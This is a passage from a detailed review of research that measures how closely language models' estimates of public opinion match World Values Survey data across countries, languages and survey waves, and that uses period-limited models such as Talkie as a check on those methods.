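The researchers also scored the average human distribution against each country as a baseline. If this average scores 0.93 against a country and a model scores 0.90, the worldwide average is the better guess, even though the model's score looks high. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the average for the United States and better for Canada, but worse for most countries, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia. Aya 23, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 did not beat the average for any country.

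The average across countries is hard to beat, however. Suppose 20, 50 and 80 percent of people in three countries answer yes to a question. The average answer, 50 percent, is a mean of 20 percentage points from the three countries' answers. The third country's answer is a mean of 30 points away, even counting its zero distance from itself. Since a real country would often do worse than the average too, a model that does worse in most countries isn't necessarily further from their views than a foreign public would be. The countries where a model beats the average are more informative, and for DeepSeek-R1 these were mainly rich countries.

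As a check, Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, cut the worked examples from five to three, and changed the percentages in the examples. Each model's country scores after these changes correlated at 0.97 or more with its original scores. But models tend to score higher against typical countries than unusual ones whatever the format, which weakens the check because their answers could change noticeably without much effect on the correlation.

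### Asking in another language

For the language experiment, Liu and colleagues chose ten countries, covering eight languages, in each of which the WVS had used only one language. They took the questions from the survey's own translated questionnaires. GPT-4 translated the instructions, and the researchers checked its translations.

The study used three kinds of prompt, each in English and in the local language. The first named no country. The second told the model to answer as a member of the country's population. The third did the same but replaced the random percentages in the worked examples with the country's real survey results. The table shows the average alignment scores of the eight models for China and Germany.

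| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Country named, real examples given | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Using the local language raised the average in every row. Across all ten countries, it improved results in more than 82 percent of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompt. Language alone did about as well as naming the country in English, and for China it did worse than naming the country and giving real examples. The best results usually came from combining the methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that language works better than existing ways of steering a model towards a country's opinions, which is a stronger claim than their tables support.

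The language of the prompt also helped much more for some countries than for others. When the prompt named no country, the average gain ranged from 0.028 for Vietnam to 0.001 for Uruguay. The gains for the other two Spanish-speaking countries, Argentina and Chile, were also below 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that a prompt in Spanish produces the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world, which may not match any one country's.

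Naming the country affected GPT-5's score more than using the local language did. Its score against China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the prompt was in Chinese, to 0.895 when an English prompt named China, and to 0.898 when a Chinese prompt named China. With no country named, using the local language brought GPT-5 closer to six of the ten countries and took it slightly further from the other four, including Germany. Smaller models did not benefit consistently from the local language either. Only two of six sizes of Qwen 2.5 matched Germans better when the prompt was in German.

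These results may be consistent with the 2023 study of GlobalOpinionQA, in which translating the questions did not make Claude's answers resemble those of the language's speakers. The two studies applied different tests. Durmus and colleagues checked whether the answers became closer to Russia's than to those of Western countries, while Liu and colleagues checked whether the match with a country improved at all. A gain of 0.02 could improve the match with a country and still leave the answers closer to those of Western countries.

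The methods also differed. The 2023 study used its own translations and one model's token probabilities, and it put the survey question directly to the model. A request in Chinese to estimate how "humans" respond may lead a model to estimate how Chinese speakers respond, even if asking in Chinese would not change the model's own answer.

Newer evidence fits this explanation. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models for their own view in seven languages, made them choose one option, and compared the choice with the answers of people interviewed in the same language. Switching from English moved Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.012 closer to those people, but moved GPT-5.4 0.005, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.010 and Qwen3-235B 0.034 further away. The models' answers changed by between 0.105 and 0.137 on average, but mostly not towards the speakers' opinions. This study also used a different answer format from Liu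 and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for the model's own view caused the difference.

### Moral judgements in the survey's languages

The experiments above averaged results across many topics. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked only at moral judgements. They used 13 of the "justifiable" questions, which also appear in the European Values Study, a sister survey to the WVS. They put each question to GPT-4o-mini ten times in every language that interviewers had used, without naming a country, and averaged its ratings on the 1-to-10 scale. For countries with several languages, they weighted the ratings by the share of interviews in each language.

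GPT-4o-mini's moral judgements varied considerably between languages, but the variation did not follow the differences between countries. The match was closest for English-speaking and Western European countries. Most other countries came out closer to rich Western ones than they are in the surveys. The results also depended on the subject:

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini's ratings compared with people's |
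|---|---|
| Tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging, false benefit claims | Much stricter, and nearly the same in every language |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Clustered around the views of rich Western countries |
| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More permissive than most non-Western publics, mixed for Western ones |
| Political violence | More permissive, with larger differences between countries |

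People in rich Western countries are more accepting of homosexuality, abortion and the other behaviours in the second row, so ratings clustered around theirs should be too permissive for most other countries. Vicario and colleagues write in one passage that the model was more restrictive than people in those countries, which conflicts with the clustering they describe elsewhere.

Some of the variation between countries is lost because the study uses language to stand in for country, which works poorly when several countries share a language. Seven Arab countries in the study used only Arabic questionnaires, so the model necessarily gave all seven the same ratings. Kenya's ratings came mostly from English prompts, because 86 percent of the interviews there were in English. The design doesn't explain all of the loss, because the ratings on bribery and tax cheating barely differed even between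 unrelated languages.

The study covers one small model from 2024, but Eriksson and colleagues found that larger, newer models also understated the differences between societies, even when prompted in the local language.

Vicario and colleagues found that language models' answers leaned most clearly towards Western views on sexuality, abortion and euthanasia. Many of the best-known moral shifts have been on these topics, so a permissive answer to an Arabic prompt could look like a forecast of Arab opinion when it is closer to current Western opinion.

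### Which survey wave fits best

To compare the waves, Liu and colleagues asked the models the 75 shared questions in English without mentioning a date, then scored the same answers against each of the three waves. They report that the models matched the latest wave best, and that their scores varied least between countries in that wave. Later researchers have cited the finding. Saha and colleagues, for example, use it as evidence that models align more with contemporary opinion.

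The result comes from a small selection of countries. Liu and colleagues kept a country only if the model's score against it was within 0.02 of the score of the average human distribution. They dropped Aya 23, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 from the comparison because fewer than five countries passed this filter for each model. The six places that passed for GPT-5 were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. The United States did not pass, so we can't tell from this result which period of American opinion GPT-5 matches. Seven places passed for DeepSeek-R1, including the United States, but only Hong Kong and Japan passed for both models.

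The filter is also biased towards the latest wave, because Liu and colleagues applied it to wave 7 data. In this invented example, a model has the alignment scores below against two countries, and the average human distribution scores 0.89 against both in wave 7.

| Country | Wave 5 | Wave 6 | Wave 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average of A and B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

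Together, the two countries show no trend. But the filter keeps A, where the wave 7 gap is 0.01, and drops B, where it is 0.05, so the model appears to match the latest wave best. The filter also removes countries that the model matches much better than the average does, which has the opposite effect, but such countries are rare. Selecting countries whose wave 7 scores fall within a narrow band may also help explain why scores varied least in that wave.

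We can't tell how much of the reported trend this accounts for, because Liu and colleagues don't report the trend for all countries. They also present the wave scores in a graph without exact figures. Choosing countries by the data available would avoid the problem. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), a study of how well models track cultural change, did this by using the 40 countries with WVS data from wave 7 and at least two of the three waves before it.

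The wave comparison also lacks the baseline that Liu and colleagues used for countries. Suppose support on a yes-or-no question falls from 80 percent to 60 percent between waves. An even split would score 0.70 against the earlier wave and 0.90 against the later one, so a model that answered at random would appear to reflect recent opinion. Scoring an even split, or the average human distribution, against each wave would show whether recent answers are easier to match.

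Even if the trend is real, the three waves span only 17 years at most, and the series ends with wave 7. Wave 7 could therefore be the best match both for a model whose answers fit 2018 perfectly and for one whose answers go beyond those of any existing public in the direction of recent change. "Contemporary" here only means closer to 2017–2022 than to 2005–2014.

The score also averages over all 75 questions. Questions on which opinion barely moved add nearly the same amount to each wave's score, so the trend depends on the minority that changed most. Liu and colleagues do not report moral questions separately. Finding the survey year closest to the model's answer for each question in each country would be more informative. This could use distances like those Saha and colleagues calculate between a model's undated answer and every available survey.

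### Why the latest wave might fit best

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that recent annotators with recent opinions judged the models' answers during post-training. The other is that mobile internet and social media have produced much more text in recent years than was available before.

Liu and colleagues tested neither explanation. All eight models had gone through post-training, so the study can't separate the effect of annotators from that of the training text. Comparing Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 with its base version could help separate them. If the base version already fits the latest wave best, annotators can't be the main cause. Liu and colleagues treat the smaller variation between countries in wave 7 as further evidence for the influence of annotators, but their filter or more recent text could produce the same pattern.

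### The model's view or its guess about people

The prompt asks for an estimate of how humans respond, which suggests a simpler explanation. If a model takes "humans" to mean people alive today and knows anything about current opinion, it should match the latest survey wave best. Its answer would then be a guess about the public, and the match would be weak evidence of the model's own moral views.

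This reading also fits the method's purpose. Liu and colleagues took the method from Meister and colleagues, who describe a stated distribution as a model's knowledge of a group's opinions and distinguish this from its ability to produce answers like the group's. When the prompt names no group, the model determines the population and date.

On this reading, DeepSeek-R1's relatively close match with the United States and Canada could mean that it overestimates how much people in general resemble North Americans. That would be a factual error, and not necessarily a preference for American or Canadian values.

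Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models contradicted themselves. They grouped questions that should receive similar answers, such as whether God, heaven, hell and life after death exist. Every model except GPT-3.5-Turbo was fully consistent on religion, democracy and equality between men and women. This test can't distinguish a model with settled opinions from one that is estimating public opinion, because a public in which most people believe in God will often mostly believe in heaven too.

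A model's own view can differ greatly from its prediction of how people would answer. In the experiments by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4's answers changed by 0.261 on average when the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would answer instead of asking for the model's own view. Naming a country caused some of that change, so the figure doesn't directly measure the gap between the model's own view and its guess about people in general.

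Researchers could measure that gap by asking each of the 75 questions twice, once asking the model to choose the answer it agrees with and once asking how people in general respond today. If only the second set of answers fitted the latest wave best, the finding would be about the models' knowledge of present-day opinion. If both sets did, that would be better evidence that the models' own moral views resemble those of recent populations, although asking for a single choice would bring back the problem of concentrated answers.

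## Whether models know how a country's values have changed

When a prompt names no year, a model's answers may fit the latest survey wave best on average, but that doesn't show whether the model can estimate how opinion has changed. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this by naming a year in the prompt. A model's estimates of Canadian opinion in 2000 and 2020, for example, should differ in the way actual opinion did.

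Both studies used population prompts, so they measured what models know about a country's people, not the views models give as their own. They also looked for the closest survey year, the year whose results best fit a model's undated answer.

### Placing 40 countries on the map

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, by Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, uses the Inglehart-Welzel map, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. The researchers placed 40 countries on it using data from waves 4 to 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS), which cover roughly 1999 to 2023. Fourteen countries took part in all four waves and 26 in three.

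Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus answered the same questions by stating distributions, and the results average ten replies to each prompt. Some prompts asked about "a population of adults", some about adults in a named country, and some about adults in a named country in the year of a particular survey. The table shows how far, on average, the models placed countries from their latest surveyed positions.

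| Model | No country named | Country named | Country and year named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.532 | 0.153 | 0.151 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.550 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.616 | 0.238 | 0.231 |

A guess that put every country at the centre of the map would be off by about 0.40 on average. (Tao and colleagues measured distances on a different scale, so their figures are not comparable.) All four models did much better than that guess when the country was named, but worse than the guess when it was not. The "population of adults" they described without a named country was therefore not an average of the world's population. It was closest to their own descriptions of a few countries. Argentina and Uruguay were among the nearest five for every model, and the United States was for three.

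Average errors by country ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were also among the five with the largest errors. Most of these places have languages with plenty of online text, so Daryani and colleagues doubt that a shortage of training data fully explains the errors.

### How much of the change the models captured

Daryani and colleagues compared the distance between a country's first and last surveyed positions with the distance between the model's positions for that country in the same two years. For the ten countries that had moved in a fairly straight line, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, the models typically captured between 45 and 68 percent of the real movement.

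The typical figures were higher, at 61 to 90 percent, for all 36 countries that had moved noticeably. However, this ratio is misleading when a country reverses direction. If a country moves 0.30 one way and then 0.25 back, it ends up 0.05 from where it started, and a model that estimates a change of 0.10 appears to capture twice the real change.

The other four countries (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus) had barely changed, with a typical movement of 0.097. Every model overstated this movement, putting it between 0.113 and 0.170. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this result if models gave every country a similar amount of change regardless of its history.

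The models did better on direction, moving between 83 and 92 percent of the 36 countries in a direction within 90 degrees of the real one. But almost all of these countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by moving every country that way.

Daryani and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models knew when each change had happened. They divided each country's path into steps from one wave to the next and measured how well the model's step matched the real one. The measure was the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Then they shuffled the model's steps between periods and measured again:

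timing signal = average match in the true order − average match after shuffling

For example, a country might become more secular in the 2000s and move towards self-expression in the 2010s. If a model reproduced this sequence, swapping its two steps would make it match the surveys much less well. A model that predicted the same diagonal move in both decades, towards secularism and self-expression at once, would score the same in either order, so its timing signal would be zero.

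| Model | Share of change captured (10 countries) | Match in true order | Match after shuffling | Timing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.56 | 0.404 | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.68 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.003 |

Only Gemini and Claude had timing signals that differed significantly from zero, and Claude's barely did. Qwen captured the most change but had no timing signal, so it seems to have applied the general trend regardless of when each country changed.

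The test is weak for most countries. A country with three surveys has only two steps, which can go in two orders, including the real one. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, the signals were larger, and GPT-5.5's also became significant. But when the researchers dropped nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's remained significant. The models may know something about the timing of cultural change, but most of their match with the surveys comes from the general trend.

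### Countries that changed direction

Knowing the general trend doesn't help a model estimate how values changed in countries that reversed course. Daryani and colleagues identified six: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They measured each reversal as an angle, where 0 degrees means the country kept going in the same direction and 180 degrees means it went back the way it came. The actual angles were between 129 and 169 degrees.

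Four models and six countries gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. To count as a success, a model had to turn by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and cover at least half the real distance on either side of the turn. The models succeeded four times: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. In three more cases, the turn was sharp enough but the movement was too small. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned by 150 degrees but covered only 19 percent of the distance.

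Even the seven sharp turns are weak evidence that the models knew about the reversals. If the models' steps pointed in random directions, a third of their turns, or eight out of 24, would be 120 degrees or more. But their steps tended to follow the general trend, so chance alone might produce fewer than eight. A fairer baseline would be how often the same models turned sharply for countries whose values had not reversed.

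### Ten thousand pairs of survey questions

A position on the map combines several questions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Saha and colleagues avoided this in their benchmark, ChronoCulture, by testing one question at a time. They took 408 questions with ordered answers from the WVS and the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The benchmark contains 10,360 pairs of a question and a country, each with the response distributions from the earliest and latest available surveys.

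The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each stated one distribution for the older year, one for the newer year, and one for the country with no year given.

A model might fail on a pair because it knows little about the country or topic in general, which is a different problem from not knowing how opinion changed. To reduce this problem, Saha and colleagues applied a knowledge filter. They measured the Wasserstein distance W between the undated prediction and the real distribution for every available survey year t, and kept the smallest:

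K = min over t of W(undated prediction, real distribution in year t)

A low K means the model's answer was close to real opinion in at least one year. The study kept the 75 percent of question-and-country pairs with the lowest K, which left 7,767 pairs for each model. A question with more survey years has more chances of a close match, so the study ranked each pair only against others with the same number of years. For Llama, the main trends were the same when the study kept 50 or 100 percent of the pairs.

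The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the real distribution, and sorted the pairs by how far opinion had moved. On that scale, the recent change Gallup found in American views on abortion would count as a strong shift.

| Change in opinion | Distance between the two years | Pairs before filtering | GPT-5.4 accurate for both years | Llama 3.3 70B accurate for both years |
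|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.03 or less | 2,607 | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Moderate | 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 | 66.4% | 47.8% |
| Strong | 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 | 37.0% | 22.8% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a model can be accurate for both years of a stable pair without any knowledge of change. Saha and colleagues tested using each model's undated prediction for both years. For stable and moderate pairs, this was more accurate than using the dated predictions. For very strong shifts, it was never accurate for both years, because one prediction can't be within 0.10 of two distributions that are more than 0.20 apart. The dated predictions were accurate for both years in 10 to 20 percent of these pairs, so models have some knowledge of the largest changes.

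### Predictions that stay close to one year

For pairs in which opinion had shifted, Saha and colleagues checked whether each prediction was closer to its own year's results than to the other year's. Both predictions were closer to their own year's results in only 9 to 15 percent of pairs, depending on the model. In 80 to 87 percent, both were closer to the results of the same year, and this was the older year about as often as the newer one. In the few remaining pairs, each prediction was closer to the other year's results.

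A model can correctly predict the direction in which opinion changed and still fail this test. If support for something rose from 30 to 60 percent and the model predicts 48 percent for the earlier date and 56 percent for the later one, both predictions are closer to the newer figure. The test results therefore need to be read alongside the amount of change that models predicted.

Models usually predicted too little change. On shifted pairs, they often gave exactly the same percentages for both years. The rate ranged from 10 percent for GPT-5.4 on very strong shifts to 56 percent for DeepSeek-V3 on moderate ones. When a model's two predictions differed, they typically captured 60 to 95 percent of a moderate shift, 38 to 50 percent of a strong one, and 26 to 40 percent of a very strong one. For instance, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama's predictions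 for the two years were similar.

On stable pairs, where opinion had hardly moved, the models made the opposite error and predicted a change of more than 0.03 in 30 to 36 percent of cases. This matches what Daryani and colleagues found for their four stable countries. Models predict some change nearly everywhere rather than simply treating culture as fixed, and the amount they predict is only loosely related to what happened.

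The surveys may account for some of the underestimate. Changes in translation, sampling or interviewing can look like shifts in opinion, and these false shifts are probably more common among the largest recorded shifts. A model with accurate information about a country's opinions would not be expected to reproduce them. Chance differences between samples are far too small to explain a shift of 0.20, since Saha and colleagues calculated that two samples of 500 people from the same population typically differ by 0.016.

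### Family and democracy

The models tracked change much better on some subjects than on others. Saha and colleagues report that, for strong and very strong shifts combined, the models were accurate for both years in 40 percent of pairs about family life but only 17 percent of those about democracy and political engagement. The models predicted the right direction of change in 94 percent of the family pairs, but in only about half of the pairs on democracy, social inequality and work, which is no better than chance.

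When opinion on democracy was stable, the models were accurate for both years in 71 percent of pairs, one of the best results for any WVS topic, so they were not simply ignorant about the subject. Changes in views on family life were easier for the models to capture, even though they were the largest changes for any ISSP topic in this group.

A more likely explanation is that people have tended to become more accepting of divorce, working mothers and unmarried couples, while support for democracy has risen in some countries and fallen in others. If so, a model could predict most changes in family attitudes by assuming that people everywhere become less traditional. One could check for this shortcut by shuffling the steps, as Daryani and colleagues did, or by comparing the models with a simple rule that always predicts less traditional views.

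The regional results fit this explanation too. In the WVS data, models were accurate for both years in 71 to 73 percent of stable pairs in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. For strong and very strong shifts, accuracy fell to 35 percent in Western countries, 19 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, and 16 percent in both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. Models got the direction right for about three quarters of these shifts in Western countries but only 43 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. A rule based on Western trends would also fail wherever opinion moved differently than in the West. However, the gap between regions was smaller in the ISSP data, so it may depend partly on the survey's questions or countries.

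The high scores on family questions are less useful than they look for locating a model on a moral shift, because a model that assumes steady liberalisation will be right about the direction of most past changes. It will be wrong about countries where views stall or reverse, and its estimates for any particular year may still be far off.

### The closest survey year

Both studies also tested which of a country's surveys a model's answer fits best when the prompt names the country but no year. Daryani and colleagues did this for the 36 countries whose values had changed noticeably. They define lag as the difference between a country's latest survey and the one that fits best. The bottom row of the table, which is not from their study, shows what would result from picking one of each country's surveys at random.

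| Model | Latest survey fits best | Average lag in waves | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 0.67 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58% | 0.69 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 0.89 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 0.97 | 7.0 |
| Random pick | 30% | 1.19 | about 8 |

Saha and colleagues found something similar for individual questions. The latest survey was the closest in only 46 to 48 percent of cases, the oldest was the closest in 37 to 38 percent, and a survey from in between was the closest in the rest.

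Both studies treat these results as signs that models often describe a country as it used to be. Daryani and colleagues write that the models' descriptions of countries lag several years behind the latest surveys. Saha and colleagues say, more cautiously, that undated predictions don't necessarily reflect the most recent attitudes.

### Why random error looks like a lag

This way of measuring lag is biased because it can match a model's answers only to existing surveys. Errors in those answers can make the model appear behind the latest survey but not ahead of it.

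A hypothetical country scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 on one axis of the map in three successive surveys. A model's answers center on the latest score but miss it by 0.12, equally often in either direction. An upward error gives 0.82, which is closest to the latest survey, and a downward error gives 0.58, which is closest to the middle one. The average lag is therefore half a wave, although the model has no tendency to describe the past.

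The models typically placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 away from their latest positions. At least eight of the 36 countries had moved by less than 0.15 per decade, so for those countries a typical error is at least as large as a decade of change.

Daryani and colleagues do not correct for this. They tested whether the average lag differed from zero, and for all four models it did. But the lag can't be negative, so its average can be zero only if the latest survey fits best in every country. Almost any model with ordinary errors would therefore show a lag on this test.

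A random pick is a more informative comparison. With n surveys, it lags by (n − 1)/2 waves on average, which is 1.5 waves for the 14 countries with four surveys and 1 wave for the 22 with three. The overall average is therefore:

(14 × 1.5 + 22 × 1) / 36 = 1.19 waves

All four models had a smaller lag than a random pick would, so their answers are closer to the present. For Claude the difference could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval around its lag runs from 0.69 to 1.25 waves. GPT-5.5's interval ends at 1.19, right at the lag for a random pick.

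Saha and colleagues make this comparison in an appendix, but only for Llama 3.3 70B. When a question had two survey years, Llama's undated prediction was closer to the newer one in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for a random pick. With three or more years, it was closest to the latest one in 36.3 percent of cases, compared with 30.9 percent for a random pick. Overall, these figures imply that a random pick would match the latest survey about 41 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Llama. The random-pick figure should be about the same for the other five models, because the knowledge filter keeps the same share of questions with each number of years.

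The finding that earlier years fit best in more than half of cases is therefore close to what chance would produce. The data show a slight preference for the latest survey.

However, a model that beats a random pick isn't necessarily up to date. The best comparison would be a simulated model whose answers reflect each country's latest position, with errors as large as the real model's. Its average lag would be between zero and the random figure. Only a lag larger than the simulated model's would show that the real model is out of date. Neither study ran such a simulation.

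The direction of the errors can also help show whether a lag is real. Most countries have moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model with an outdated picture should place them too close to the traditional and survival ends. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 did place countries slightly too close to the traditional end, by about 0.05, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen placed them too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12. Qwen also placed countries too far towards the secular end, yet it had a measured lag of 4.7 years.

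The models' answers to the two moral questions on the map also look more permissive than the surveys. On the 1-to-10 scale, the models' average estimate was 4.32 for homosexuality and 4.14 for abortion, compared with 3.58 and 3.23 among the people surveyed. The comparison is rough because the survey averages combine all the waves and give some countries more weight than others. A general lean towards Western views could also raise the models' estimates and hide a real lag.

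The survey year that best matches any single answer is even less reliable. When Saha and colleagues replaced their standard instruction with one telling Llama to imagine a nationally representative survey, or 100 adults, its predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average. That is as large as many of the moderate shifts in the benchmark, so slightly rewording the instruction could easily change which year fits best.

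### Best on average, but not for most countries

Averaged over the 36 countries, all four models' answers were closest to the latest survey wave, and the fit got steadily worse for older waves. Yet for Claude and GPT-5.5, an earlier wave fitted best in most countries. Both results can be true because the average reflects how much better one wave fits than another, which a count of countries leaves out. The invented figures below give an example.

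| Country | Distance from latest survey | Distance from previous survey | Closest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.25 | Latest |
| B | 0.20 | 0.17 | Previous |
| C | 0.20 | 0.17 | Previous |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.20 | Latest |

The latest survey has the lower average distance because it fits country A much better, although the previous survey fits the other two countries slightly better. Claude's real average distances are almost equal, at 0.180 from the latest survey and 0.184 from the previous one.

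Wave 7, the latest, fitted Claude's answers best in 13 countries, wave 6 in 11, wave 5 in eight and wave 4 in four. Wave 7 was the most common match, but an earlier wave fitted better in 23 of the 36 countries. An average over countries can therefore support the claim that models match recent opinion best, while giving little information about which year best fits the model's answers about a particular country.

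### Whether part of the lag is real

Models' knowledge may lag behind the present. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on factual questions whose answers change from year to year. Llama 2 was trained on text up to 2022, but it mostly gave answers that were correct in earlier years, such as 2019. This may be because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the most recent years are always thinly covered in the training text. Models' knowledge of public opinion might lag in the same way, but neither of the 2026 studies tested this.

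If a model's answers to undated questions lag behind the present, naming the year of the latest survey should make them more current and more accurate. Daryani and colleagues found that it barely changed accuracy, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.005 for Claude to a gain of 0.009 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that naming a recent year does not correct a model's lag. But the result would be the same if there were no lag because the model already treated undated questions as being about the present.

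Some results from ChronoCulture support this second reading. GPT-4o gave exactly the same percentages when given the newer year as when given no year in 50 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the older year. The other models also did this more often for the newer year. When only one of a model's two dated predictions was accurate, it was more often the one for the newer year. In strongly shifted pairs, for example, the models were accurate for only the newer year about a third of the time and for only the older year about a quarter.

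Naming a year helped in 20 to 44 percent of cases and hurt in about as many, so the average benefit was close to zero. It clearly helped only when values had shifted very strongly between the two years and the prompt named the older one. This brought every model closer to the real answers, by between 0.03 and 0.05, while naming the newer year of the same pairs made almost no difference. We would expect this from models that describe the present by default and can move part of the way back when the prompt asks for an earlier date. The results don't rule out a model whose picture of the present is a few years old and which has no newer information.

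The eighth wave of the WVS should help separate these explanations. Once its data are available, researchers can check whether the same undated answers fit wave 8 better than wave 7.

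## Models trained only on text from an earlier period

One way to check whether surveys can date a model's moral views is to try them on a period-limited model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date. If a model has read nothing written after 1930, its answers should fit old surveys better than recent ones. If they don't, we have less reason to trust the method for dating current models. Prompting a current model to answer as someone in 1930 would can't replace this check, because no prompt can fully remove its knowledge of later events, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs*.

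### Talkie, a model from 1930

Talkie, released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters and was the largest period-limited model its developers knew of at the time. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The training cutoff is 31 December 1930 because US copyright has expired on works published up to then.

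Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. A library may record the wrong date for a book, and a modern edition of an old work may have a new introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter that checks short word sequences in each document for signs of a later date. They also avoided the newest software for turning scanned pages into text, because it sometimes inserted modern facts. Even so, Talkie can produce information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

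Post-training can introduce modern influences even if the original training text contains none. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They next had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, then trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After post-training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern chatbot.

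Claude judged how well Talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but may still have favoured replies that suit present-day values. The etiquette manuals could have the opposite effect. One dates from 1859, and such books tell readers how they ought to behave, so they may make Talkie sound more proper than most people were in 1930. The base model avoids both problems but is harder to get answers from.

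### Other period-limited models

Several other groups have built models of this kind. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913* and compare it with others, including GPT-1900. Göttlich and colleagues, economic historians in Zurich, have trained a family of models called Ranke-4B.

| Model | Training cutoff | Parameters | Source of the answers used in post-training |
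|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | Old reference books, then feedback and conversations from Claude |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | Documents from before 1913 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | Modern language models |
| Ranke-4B | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | About 4 billion | Texts from before each cutoff |

TypewriterLM has the strictest post-training of the first three. Every word in an example answer had to appear in the old document the answer came from, except for a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". The researchers still used Claude Opus to write questions for the first 1,000 answers, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

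A training cutoff gives only the latest possible date for a model's views. TypewriterLM's training text runs from 1700 to 1913, and most of it comes from the nineteenth century. If a survey dated the model's views to 1870, that might be correct despite the 1913 cutoff. A proper check of the date would therefore have to account for how much of the training text comes from each decade.

### Testing for leaks

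To look for later knowledge, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025. They gave each model a description of an event with its year, and measured how improbable the text was according to the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

Surprise began to rise around the training cutoff for the period-limited models and stayed higher for later events. Surprise stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model.

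They also asked the models to explain events and give the year. Talkie answered correctly for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff, TypewriterLM for 6.2 percent and GPT-1900 for 5.6 percent. For events after the cutoff, no model got more than 0.1 percent right. This does not rule out that later text leaked into the training data, because a model that can recall only 6 percent of the events from before its cutoff would probably fail to recall most leaked events too.

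The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. Catalogues sometimes list a serial under the year it began, so volumes published decades later passed the date filter. A volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act could also contain later views on race. Luo and colleagues say social values from after 1913 may have leaked into the model, and that this would be hard to detect.

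This weakens the check on the survey method. If TypewriterLM gave a surprisingly modern answer to a moral question, the survey result alone wouldn't show whether the answer came from leaked text or from a minority view published before 1913.

Models trained only on older text may also misunderstand modern questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent.

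### Twelve moral questions

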